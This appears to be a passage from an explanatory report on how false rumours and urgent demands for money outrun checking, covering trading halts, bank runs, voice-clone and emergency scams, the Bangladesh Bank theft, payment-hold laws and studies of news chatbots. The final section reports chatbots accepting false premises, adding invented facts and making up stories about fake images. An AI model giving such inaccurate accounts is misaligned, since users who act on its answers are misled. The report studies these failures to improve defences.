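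A pause may also end before the news can be checked. Ten minutes would have been long enough for the Associated Press's denial to appear, but not Vinci's. In Paris, where the limit for large shares was then 10%, trading in Vinci's shares stopped three times, twice as the price fell and once as it rose after the denial. The AMF afterwards asked the exchange to consider a tighter limit and a minimum pause long enough for people to assess the situation.

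### Trading through the night

Major US exchanges scheduled their own overnight trading to start at 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026. Until then, only some brokers and private venues had offered it. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that overnight trades were 0.8% of the total in the spring, and that analysts expect larger price swings than in the daytime. With so few people trading, a false report needs to convince fewer of them to move the price. Press officers at the company it describes are also likely to be asleep, so V and C grow.

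Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) sets the overnight limits, which the SEC approved in August. Between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., a share cannot trade more than 20% below the lower of its official close and its 7:45 p.m. price, or more than 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closed at $100 and traded at $98 at 7:45 p.m., the limits would be $78.40 and $120. An 18% fall like Vinci's would be within the limits. Cheap shares have wider limits because each limit must be at least $3 from the reference price, so a $5 share could fall to $2.

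Trading doesn't pause automatically when a share reaches an overnight limit, but the listing exchange can declare a halt, which stops trading in the share until at least 4 a.m. That gives the company hours to respond, but it also prevents everyone who wants to sell for honest reasons from doing so.

Neither the daytime nor the overnight limits apply from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. or in the first hours after the close, when WeWork's shares more than doubled. The exchanges deliberately left the early morning free of limits because companies often publish real news then and investors need to be able to react to it.

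### How halts can backfire

Investors who expect a trading halt may hurry to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. On 7 January the index reached both levels within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule within a day and said the limits had drawn prices towards them.

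A halt can also make a rumour more believable. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 pauses in individual shares and funds that year, or about 43 a day, so traders in small companies are used to them. But the roughly one thousand largest companies together had only about two pauses every five trading days. If one of those shares stops trading just after a rumour appears, many people will assume the rumour is true.

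Someone could also trigger a pause on purpose. In a share that few people trade, a handful of orders may be enough to push the price to its limit and hold it there for 15 seconds. A pause at 3:52 p.m. would stop ordinary trading until the close and leave a single auction to set the closing price, which could benefit a trader whose contract depends on that price. Tighter limits would make this cheaper, which is a good reason not to set them very tight.

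### Who loses when the price recovers

The trillions of dollars in losses reported after these episodes are mostly changes on paper. If a company has 100 million shares and the price dips by $4, journalists will report that $400 million vanished. Shareholders who don't trade during the dip lose nothing once the price recovers. If 500,000 shares change hands during the dip, at an average of $2 below the normal price, the sellers lose $1 million and the buyers gain it.

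Investors can lose money on a rumour they never heard, because a fall in price can trigger the sale of their shares. Many leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and a short dip sets these off automatically. Others have borrowed money to buy shares, and their broker may sell the shares without asking when the price drops.

Exchanges rarely cancel trades made on false news, though it would seem fair to do so. US exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, meaning one with an obvious mistake, for example in the price or the number of shares. Somebody who sells at $96 because they believe a false rumour has made no such mistake. Even after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, exchanges cancelled only trades more than 60% away from the earlier price.

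There are good reasons to be so strict about cancelling trades. Suppose a trader buys a share at $96 during the panic and sells it at $98. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, the trader still owes the second buyer a share and has to buy one at $100, losing $2. Traders who feared this would stay away during a panic, and prices would fall further. Cancelling every later trade as well would hurt people who had nothing to do with the rumour.

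An exchange that halts a share late may have slightly more scope to review earlier trades. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Texas Halts Rules Get a Minor Polish* describes a rule that lets one exchange backdate a halt in exceptional circumstances and review trades made since the halt's official start. In the opening example, the fund would still have to persuade the exchange that a 4% fall was exceptional.

### Prosecution

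Prosecutors can discourage the next fraud, though they can't restore the price that a seller should have received. A New York jury convicted Larmore, and in March 2025 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, according to *Former Real Estate CEO Sentenced To Five Years In Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The American Bankruptcy Institute lists earlier criminal cases over schemes involving shares in Fitbit, Avon and Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory.

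These defendants needed a brokerage account to profit from the lie, which gave investigators a trail to follow. A hoaxer who doesn't trade, or who trades through accounts in several countries, is much harder to find. When Bloomberg's appeal was heard in 2021, five years after the Vinci release, nobody had identified the people behind it, and the only party penalized in court was Bloomberg, for repeating the hoax.

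### Rumours that start bank runs

A share price can recover once the truth is out, but a false rumour that a bank is in trouble can become true. Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit. If enough customers withdraw at once, a sound bank has to sell assets quickly at a loss and can fail. So even a customer who knows the rumour is false has a reason to withdraw if others seem likely to believe it.

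Bank runs have become very fast. Washington Mutual lost about $17 billion of deposits over ten days in September 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on 9 March 2023. They had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. That run began with real losses, so a fact-check would not have stopped it. But it shows that a bank facing a false rumour may have less than a day to respond.

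In May 2019 a false rumour spread on WhatsApp that Metro Bank, a British lender, was about to fail, and customers queued at branches in west London to empty their safe-deposit boxes. The bank denied the rumour and survived. It had admitted a serious accounting error earlier that year, which made people more likely to believe the rumour and doubt the denial.

A denial is more convincing if it comes with a guarantee. US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so most people lose nothing by waiting for the facts. Customers with more than that still have a reason to withdraw their money, and at Silicon Valley Bank they held most of the deposits. To reassure them, the central bank has to be ready to lend quickly enough that the bank can pay everyone who asks.

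## Stopping urgent demands for money

Unlike a trader who sells on a false rumour, someone who gets a panicked call from a supposed grandchild usually has time to check the story, because the caller invented the deadline. Emergency scams work by keeping the victim from using that time.

### How an emergency call works

In a typical call, a young man in tears says he has caused a car crash and is at a police station. A "lawyer" then takes the phone and asks for £4,000 in bail within the hour. He says the court has forbidden anyone to discuss the case and that a courier will collect the cash.

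The caller's story of a crisis explains both the hurry and the unfamiliar number. The deadline sets D at 60 minutes, but V, the time needed to ring the grandson, is only about five. C is zero because the person checking is also the person deciding, so the time margin is about 60 − 5 = 55 minutes. The caller therefore has to prevent the check, so he demands secrecy and often keeps the victim on the line. If the victim obeys, V has no upper limit and even a deadline of a week would be too short. Cash makes the payment final because no bank can recall it.

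Some gangs also supply a false confirmation from a second impostor, who seems to back up the first. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes callers who pose as staff of a bank, phone company or insurer and report a suspicious transaction. When the victim denies making it, the caller passes them to a fake government official, who accuses them of money laundering and orders them to move money to a "safety account". This pattern made up 94% of Singapore's official-impersonation cases in the first half of 2026.

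A familiar account doesn't prove who is asking either. In 391 cases over the same six months, scammers took over someone's WhatsApp account and asked that person's contacts for money, often as an emergency loan. Victims typically found out only when they checked with the account's real owner, which would have worked just as well before they paid.

### What cloned voices change

Many people would trust a relative's voice more than a text message, and AI can now copy a voice from a short recording. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio were enough for an "85% voice match".

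Listeners are poor at recognizing cloned voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments by Barrington and colleagues (2025) in which people judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Other experiments have given quite different figures. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) puts accuracy in most earlier studies between 60% and 80%, but cites one in which people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time. It also cites evidence that replaying a clip or spending longer on it makes no significant difference. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested scam calls, and its 22 participants classified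 37.5% of the clips correctly. That is worse than chance, but the sample was small and the participants showed almost no measurable ability to tell human and AI voices apart, so the safest conclusion is that they were guessing.

Suppose a mother thinks there is a 50% chance that a call in her son's voice is a scam, and that she judges real and cloned voices correctly 60% of the time. If she decides that the voice is real, the chance of a scam falls only to 40%. If she rings her son and he answers from his desk, she knows the call was a scam. The participants in these experiments also knew that some of the voices were fake, and nobody had frightened them first.

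The amount of money people have lost to cloning is less clear. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports that the FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. The FBI received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of almost $893 million, about 5% of the $17.7 billion that Americans lost to cyber-enabled fraud. The count covers all uses of AI in scams, including fake investment schemes, and depends on victims knowing that AI was involved.

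UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows that British losses to impersonation scams and to "CEO fraud", in which the scammer poses as the victim's boss, fell to record lows in 2025, while losses to romance, investment and purchase scams, which can develop over weeks or months, reached record highs. Cloning has weakened a check that people used to rely on, but many scammers evidently succeed without cloning.

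### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Thieves can also choose a moment when the people who could stop a payment are away. In January 2016, hackers who were already inside the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, installed malware that captured the login details for SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders. On Thursday 4 February they sent 35 false orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept an account. According to TBS Graduates' *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*, the orders totalled $951 million. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. A misspelling of "Foundation" led to the recovery of $20 million on its way to Sri Lanka, but $81 million reached the Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila.

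Bangladesh's weekend was Friday and Saturday, while New York and Manila closed on Saturday and Sunday. Monday was Chinese New Year, a public holiday in the Philippines. Dhaka Tribune (2016) points out that sending the orders on a Thursday took advantage of all these closures.

| Day | Dhaka | New York | Manila | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | Open | Open | Open | The hackers send the orders, and the New York Fed queries some of them |
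| Friday 5 February | Weekend | Open | Open | $22.7 million leaves one of the Manila accounts |
| Saturday 6 February | Weekend | Weekend | Weekend | Bangladesh Bank discovers the fraud and tries to reach New York |
| Sunday 7 February | Open | Weekend | Weekend | Bangladesh Bank's main server is still down |
| Monday 8 February | Open | Open | Holiday | Bangladesh Bank sends formal requests to stop the payments |
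| Tuesday 9 February | Open | Open | Open | RCBC receives the warnings, and nearly $58 million moves on |

All three offices were open on the Thursday and then not again until the Tuesday.

The New York Fed had sent two messages on the Thursday about "doubtful" payment instructions. According to Financial Advisor, Bangladesh Bank took two days to detect the fraud, partly because it had a faulty printer and few weekend staff. On the Saturday its officials rang a number from the New York Fed's website and reached nobody, then sent four emails and a fax. In one email, sent at 1:30 p.m., they asked the Fed to halt all payments, according to South China Morning Post's *Faulty printer and software led to theft of US$81 million*. The officials could not send formal stop requests until their server was working again on Monday afternoon.

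By then Manila was on holiday. Inquirer's *Timeline* shows that RCBC was asked to refund the money or freeze whatever had already moved. Documents obtained by Fortune (2016) show that warnings reached the bank's settlements department from 9:15 a.m. on Tuesday, but most of the money still got away that day.

One of the two large withdrawals, $22.7 million, left within about a day. Discovering the fraud took two days, so nobody in Dhaka could have saved that money. The other $58 million stayed in Manila for about four days, but discovering the fraud took two of them and getting the warning to RCBC took nearly all the rest, leaving hours at most to stop the withdrawal. If the hackers had struck at the start of an ordinary week, Bangladesh Bank might have answered the Fed's queries the next morning.

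RCBC's internal memos also describe what seems to have been an earlier hold on the money, which the bank lifted after the branch manager assured her superiors that the transactions were legitimate. The accounts were at her own branch and, according to Eastern Eye, all were under false names. A hold does little good if one person's assurance is enough to lift it and nobody else has checked the accounts.

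### Checks for a family, a clerk and a bank

No published trial seems to have measured how much call-backs or second approvers reduce fraud. The case for them rests on how the scams work and how victims eventually discover them.

A family member who gets an emergency call should end it and ring the relative on a number they already have. If there's no answer, they can try someone who is likely to be with that person. They can also look up the police station or hospital and ring its main number. If the request came through a messaging account, they should check it another way, such as by an ordinary phone call, because a thief may control the account. Some families agree on a code word. It is quick to use, but people forget it under stress or can be tricked into revealing it, so it shouldn't replace the call.

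A caller's demand for secrecy is a reason to make a phone call to check the story. If the emergency is real, checking delays help for the relative by five minutes. Hurry makes people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and a frightened grandparent may be no better at judging a caller's story, so it is easier to follow a rule agreed in advance than to judge each story.

Firms face a version of the scam called business email compromise, in which a criminal writes as a supplier or a manager. The FBI puts American losses to it at $3 billion in 2025. In Singapore, losses almost tripled to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, from 262 cases that averaged about S$219,000. Often the criminal announces a change of bank details, sometimes with an invoice that carries the supplier's real letterhead, signature and stamp. Victims often learn the truth when the real supplier complains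 about not being paid, which may be weeks later, though phoning the supplier to check would have taken minutes.

The payments clerk should confirm the request by calling a number from the firm's existing records, since a forged email can include a false phone number. A second person should then approve any new payee, change of bank details or large urgent payment. If each of them misses one forgery in five and they check separately, only one in 25 gets past both. But if the second approver just reads the same forged email, almost one in five may still get through.

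The rule has to apply to the chief executive's requests too, and managers should never punish a clerk for delaying a genuine one. If the second approver has gone home on a Friday evening, the payment should wait until Monday unless a named deputy can check it. Firms also need emergency numbers for their bank that somebody answers at weekends, which Bangladesh Bank lacked.

Banks have better evidence that stepping in helps. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police if they suspect that a criminal is deceiving a customer. UK Finance counts 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and £58.8 million kept from criminals, or almost £4,900 a call. In April 2025, two vulnerable customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to their branch for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A staff member called the police, who arrested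 both roofers. The £58.8 million is accurate only if the customers would otherwise have paid, which seems likely in the roofing case but is hard to prove across thousands of calls.

A bank also has to prove its identity when it calls a customer. Singapore's major banks now send a notification through their apps at the start of a genuine call, so the customer can check that the call is real without hanging up.

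### Getting the money back

Anyone who has already paid should ring their bank at once, without waiting to work out exactly what happened, because scammers may already be moving the money. They should then report the crime to the police. The bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left. In the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), the minister in charge says that attempts to recall money can fail because scammers move funds quickly between many accounts.

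Official totals don't show how the chance of recovery falls hour by hour. The Bangladesh theft suggests it can fall in steps. About 28% of the money in Manila left on the first afternoon, and almost all the rest stayed there until Tuesday. A victim can't know when the next transfer will happen, so even a report that seems late is worth making.

The available recovery rates also measure different things. According to Security Point Break (2026), the FBI's recovery team dealt with 3,900 incidents in 2025 in which criminals tried to take $1.16 billion, and it froze $679 million, or 58%. That was less than 4% of the year's losses to cyber-enabled fraud, because most cases never went through this process, so a typical victim doesn't have a 58% chance of recovering money.

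Singapore's police froze S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, equal to about 24% of the S$410.6 million in losses reported for that period. Some of the frozen money may come from earlier thefts, and freezing it does not mean that victims have got it back. The ratio was about 12% for cryptocurrency and 26% for other money. The police and their partners also stopped victims from losing at least another S$127.1 million by stepping in before they paid, which is more than the police froze afterwards.

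### What a hold costs

Banks can't question every customer, so they hold the payments that look most suspicious. For example, a bank that handles 10,000 payments, 50 of them fraudulent, might hold 200, catching 30 frauds and delaying 170 genuine payments.

| | Held | Not held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Genuine | 170 | 9,780 | 9,950 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

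The bank catches 60% of the frauds and delays only 1.7% of the genuine payments. But genuine payments are so much more common than frauds that 85% of the customers it holds up are making genuine payments.

Under the rule for holds, with p = 0.15, these payments are worth holding if a fraud costs more than about 5.7 times (0.85 / 0.15) as much as a delay. If the average fraud takes £2,000 and the average delay costs a customer £20, the holds save £60,000 and cost £3,400. They would break even if the average delay cost £353.

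Holding another 200 payments may not be worthwhile, because they will look less suspicious than the first 200 and perhaps only five will be fraudulent. Holding them would save £10,000 but delay 195 genuine payments, so the break-even cost falls to £51 per delayed payment. A bank that looked only at the average over all 400 payments would miss this fall.

The calculation also assumes that the bank stops every fraudulent payment it holds. If half of the 30 victims insist on paying anyway, the savings from the first 200 holds drop to £30,000. The bank therefore has to use the delay, for example to call the customer or send an enquiry to the receiving bank.

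### Laws that allow delay

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) requires objective facts to support that suspicion, so an unusual payment justifies questions but doesn't automatically justify a delay. The bank can contact the customer or the police, and must release the payment early if it resolves its suspicion. Weekends don't count towards the limit, so they don't reduce the bank's time to check, but they do make the customer wait longer.

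During the consultation, some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious after four days but had found nothing new. The regulator answered that the delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment. So when time runs out, the bank has to pay or refuse under its existing rules, even if it has learned nothing more.

A separate British rule, in force since 7 October 2024, makes banks refund most victims of domestic transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives both a reason to use holds well. Without refunds, a bank annoys its customer if it delays a payment, but the customer bears the loss if the bank lets a fraud through. Receiving banks have even less reason to worry about accounts that criminals open with them.

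According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), scam losses on Britain's main instant payment system were about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure, 88% over 18 months, because it leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible. Banks spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration.

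It's hard to tell how much of the fall the refund rule caused, since it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that losses fell most at the banks with the worst records, which had the most to gain from improving. But banks with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Losses to international transfer scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025, and some of that may be fraud that moved there. The evaluation also can't isolate the effect of longer payment delays, because banks didn't supply comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine.

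Singapore allows two kinds of delay that are much more specific. Since 15 October 2025, its major banks have applied a rule to accounts with at least S$50,000. If a transfer would bring the total leaving the account within 24 hours to more than half of the balance, the bank holds it for 24 hours or rejects it, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore (2025). For an account with S$60,000, a single transfer of more than S$30,000 would trigger the rule. A fixed threshold is easy for customers to understand, but a scammer can also learn it and ask for a little less than half.

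The second power is for victims who won't believe the warnings. The Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025, lets officers order banks to block a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. An order lasts 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. By 15 February 2026 the police had issued 12 orders, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, and the police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer. The other two had run out of extensions.

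Singapore's scam losses fell by 17.9% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Twelve orders can't explain much of the drop, and the government introduced many other measures over the same period, including limits on SIM cards and new rules for online platforms.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework puts duties on more than banks. On 28 May 2026 the Australian Treasury (2026) named banks, telecoms companies and large digital platforms as the first industries it will cover. They will have to prevent, detect and disrupt scams or face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention. Gilbert + Tobin (2026) reports that a draft rule would also give automatic refunds for verified losses under A$3,000. Most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, so there are no results to compare yet.

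| Measure | Who can delay the payment | Maximum delay | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK payment delays | The payer's bank | Four business days | No comparable figures on holds |
| UK refunds | Adds no delay itself, but gives banks a reason to use one | None | Domestic scam losses down about 21% |
| Singapore's rule on large withdrawals | The payer's bank | 24 hours, unless it rejects the transfer | No separate figures |
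| Singapore's restriction orders | The police | About six months with all extensions | 12 orders by 15 February 2026 |
| Australia's framework | Depends on codes still in draft | Not yet settled | None, as most duties start in 2027 |

### Who bears the delay

An average cost of £20 per delay can hide a few large losses. Suppose that 165 of the 170 genuine customers in the worked example lose £5 worth of time each, and the other five miss a deadline that costs them £3,000 each. The total is £15,825, still far below the £60,000 saved, but those five customers bear £15,000 of it and gain nothing in return.

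British law makes banks cover only part of such a loss. The bank has to pay any interest and charges that the delay causes, such as a credit card company's late fee, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. It doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses an investment opportunity. The technical volume of Frontier Economics's evaluation reports particular concern about businesses, whose payments tend to be larger and may be for wages, supplies or property. A late payroll harms employees who never dealt with the bank.

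Banks also aim their checks at certain customers. One told Frontier Economics that it concentrated on vulnerable people, including older customers with large balances and little experience of technology. This focuses protection on the customers likely to lose the most, but it also means older people have to justify their spending more often than younger ones. Britain's financial ombudsman has received relatively few complaints about delays, and some customers were grateful once they understood why the bank had stepped in.

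Fintech News Singapore reports that a customer in Singapore complained about a hold on a transfer to their own account at another bank. A scam can look the same, because criminals sometimes get victims to open an account and then take control of it. Banks could partly remedy the problem by letting customers arrange large payments in advance. Someone buying a house knows the completion date weeks ahead, so the bank can check the solicitor's account before the money is due. The banks' association says Singapore's rule already exempts bill payments and standing instructions.

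### Coached victims

Scammers prepare their victims to lie to the bank when it tries to help them. They may tell a victim to say that the money is for building work, or claim that the bank's staff are under investigation and must not learn the truth.

A bank's standard questions lose most of their value once scammers know them. Suppose that 90% of genuine customers give a reassuring answer and that 80% of coached victims do too. If the chance of fraud was 15% before the question, a reassuring answer lowers it only to about 14%. The bank learns more from facts that the scammer can't script, such as how old the receiving account is and whether other customers have reported it. It can also ask whether anyone has told the customer what to say. Some victims will deny it, but they will at least learn from the question that scammers do this.

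Refusing the payment may not be enough, because a customer who trusts the scammer may pay through another bank, as firms warned the Financial Conduct Authority. The regulator's final guidance lets banks use the delay to talk the customer out of paying at all. Persuading the customer takes longer than checking a fact. One phone call can disprove a story about a grandson in jail, but a person who has spent months in love with an invented partner may reject any evidence the bank produces.

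Singapore passed its law on restriction orders with such victims in mind. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* gives the example of a 64-year-old woman who lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover. An order covers all of a person's banks, so the victim can't get round it by switching. It also takes away an adult's control of their own money. Ten of the first 12 people placed under orders had to ask the police for access to money for daily expenses, and the police approved every request. Banks said graduated limits would instead require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to make that a priority.

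Even six months may be too short. The two orders that expired did so because the law allowed no further extension, even if the people concerned still believed the scammer.

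## How an AI assistant should answer questions about claims nobody has checked yet

When a voter asks an AI assistant about a rumour, the assistant has to answer within seconds, and the voter may act on the answer within minutes. The assistant can't make the voter wait while it checks, as a bank can hold a payment it doubts. Many people now look things up with chatbots. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them.

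Unlike a newspaper or a note on X, an assistant reaches the person deciding at the moment they ask, so C, the time a correction takes to arrive, is almost zero. But V is as long as ever. A new event isn't in the model's training data, so the assistant has to search the web. In the first hours, the search may return only the rumour and its copies, and twenty copies of one video can look like independent sources.

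### Questions about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on fresh news for 14 days in February 2026. Each day, an AI model used articles from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, to write 25 questions per region about specific details, such as a figure or a place. The 2,100 questions had five options each, and every chatbot could search the web.

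Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, and the best got 95.6%. Multiple choice makes the task easier, though, because the chatbots can recognise the right answer among the options. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked questions in both formats, and average accuracy was 87% with the options and about 70% without them.

Other results look much worse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The gap may be smaller than it seems, because a long answer makes many claims. If it makes ten, and each is independently right 96% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about a third.

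Most of the errors in the BBC test came from retrieval. A chatbot with web search turns the question into search terms, picks some of the pages that come back and writes an answer from them. In 39% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot found nothing useful, and in 33% it found a page on the same subject with different details. It misread the right page in only 3%. Three AI models sorted the errors into these categories and all agreed on only 55% of them, so the shares are rough. But switching off search also had a large effect, lowering scores on the North American questions from 89–97% to 51–61%.

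Chatbots can go wrong when they answer from sources in another language. A BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered from English-language pages that put the figure at 10–12%. Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi, where the average was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. They would probably do even worse on a rumour about a local election in a language with little searchable news.

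Questions about BBC stories are an easy case because a major news organisation had already published every answer, and other outlets usually had too. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never cited the BBC, yet they got 85% and 90% of the questions right. A planted rumour is harder because the false version is online from the start, while the true version may not appear anywhere for hours. During that time, a chatbot that is very good at finding the page that best matches the question will find the false version.

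### Before and after the fact-check

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, ran a test closer to the planted rumour. From February 2026 its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing a fact-check of each, then asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a window on a Ryanair plane as real. Once the fact-check was online, all three answered correctly.

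Publishing a fact-check didn't always correct the models' answers. Two Gemini models still treated an AI-made picture of the Earth as a real photograph. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. One Gemini model made the opposite error, dismissing real footage of a market fire as AI-generated both before and after the fact-check.

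Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't yield an error rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. That may well be true of the current product. But Google retested the claims after Full Fact got in touch, when fact-checks were already available, so the results are little evidence of how Gemini handles a claim that nobody has checked.

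### Questions that assume the rumour is true

People who have just seen a rumour that a candidate withdrew may ask why the candidate withdrew, rather than whether the rumour is true. Suzgun and colleagues tested how four of the chatbots handle questions that assume something false. They changed one detail in real news stories and asked each chatbot 100 questions. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche were, and one of the answer options was the BBC's description of the nine people who had died. The questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", and chatbots got credit for abstaining. The researchers also counted how often each chatbot noticed the false detail.

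| Chatbot | Ordinary questions, all regions | Questions with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 did little better than guessing, which would score 17%. Claude's low score is less alarming because Claude often pointed out the false premise and then picked one of the other options anyway. Users who read its reasoning would have had some warning, while most GPT-5 users would have had none. The questions were all in English and designed to mislead, so the results are better evidence of how chatbots fail than of how often they fail.

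Chatbots do much better with false stories that have been around for a while. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

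Some of NPR's stories were seven months old, so reporters and fact-checkers had already had time to answer them, but nobody had published a correction of the details that Suzgun and colleagues invented. Reliable sources are scarcest in the first hour of a rumour, and NPR also cites a working paper which found that AI tools are wrong more often when such sources are scarce.

### What curated evidence can do

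One remedy is to give the model good evidence instead of leaving it to search. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored each model's ratings from 0 to 1 using macro F1, which gives the six ratings equal weight. Without search or supplied evidence, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a source. When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, scores rose by 233% on average, and the best reached 0.90.

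The summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was nearly always among those supplied. So the test mostly shows that a model can repeat an existing fact-check. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test breaking news, where there is no fact-check to supply.

A developer can still collect evidence in advance. Before an election, that could include the official list of candidates, the rules for withdrawing, and the web pages where each campaign and broadcaster publishes statements. Garfield's indexed files served the same purpose in 1880. The developer can also spot a suspect video early, because thousands of people may ask the assistant about it within an hour. Staff could then contact the election authority and give the assistant the reply as soon as it arrives. Because the staff would have a lot of influence over what voters read that night, the developer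 should keep a public record of what they added and when.

### Judging images and video

In tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, between February and August 2026, six chatbots rejected every election conspiracy theory put to them, although the testers posed as believers and pressed the point. But half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to the overall figure quoted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Ahmed gives the example of Claude, which rebutted a claim about a bribed election worker but then added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

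ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found similar resistance. No model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time, though Muse Spark and Gemini gave vague or hedged answers to 22% and 18% of them. Stories about rigged machines and dumped ballots have been rebutted in print for years. Lawrence Norden, one of the Brennan Center researchers, told Hendrix that he expects most new election rumours to reuse these old themes. That would help chatbots, but a new accusation against one candidate has no published rebuttals yet.

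Most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests also failed to recognise AI-made media, and some invented a story about the event shown in a fake picture or credited the picture to a real photographer. Since August 2026, a California law has required large AI companies to put a digital label in the images their tools generate and to offer free detection tools. Most chatbots still don't check for these labels, according to Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026). Norden said Gemini had begun checking. It reported what it found in the file and told users to look for other evidence too, which is about as much as a label can support.

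One company's detection tool may not be able to read another company's labels. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* covers thirteen companies and concludes that their tools need work. Users can't rely on their own eyes either. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* reports that US adults do barely better than chance with images from models released since 2025.

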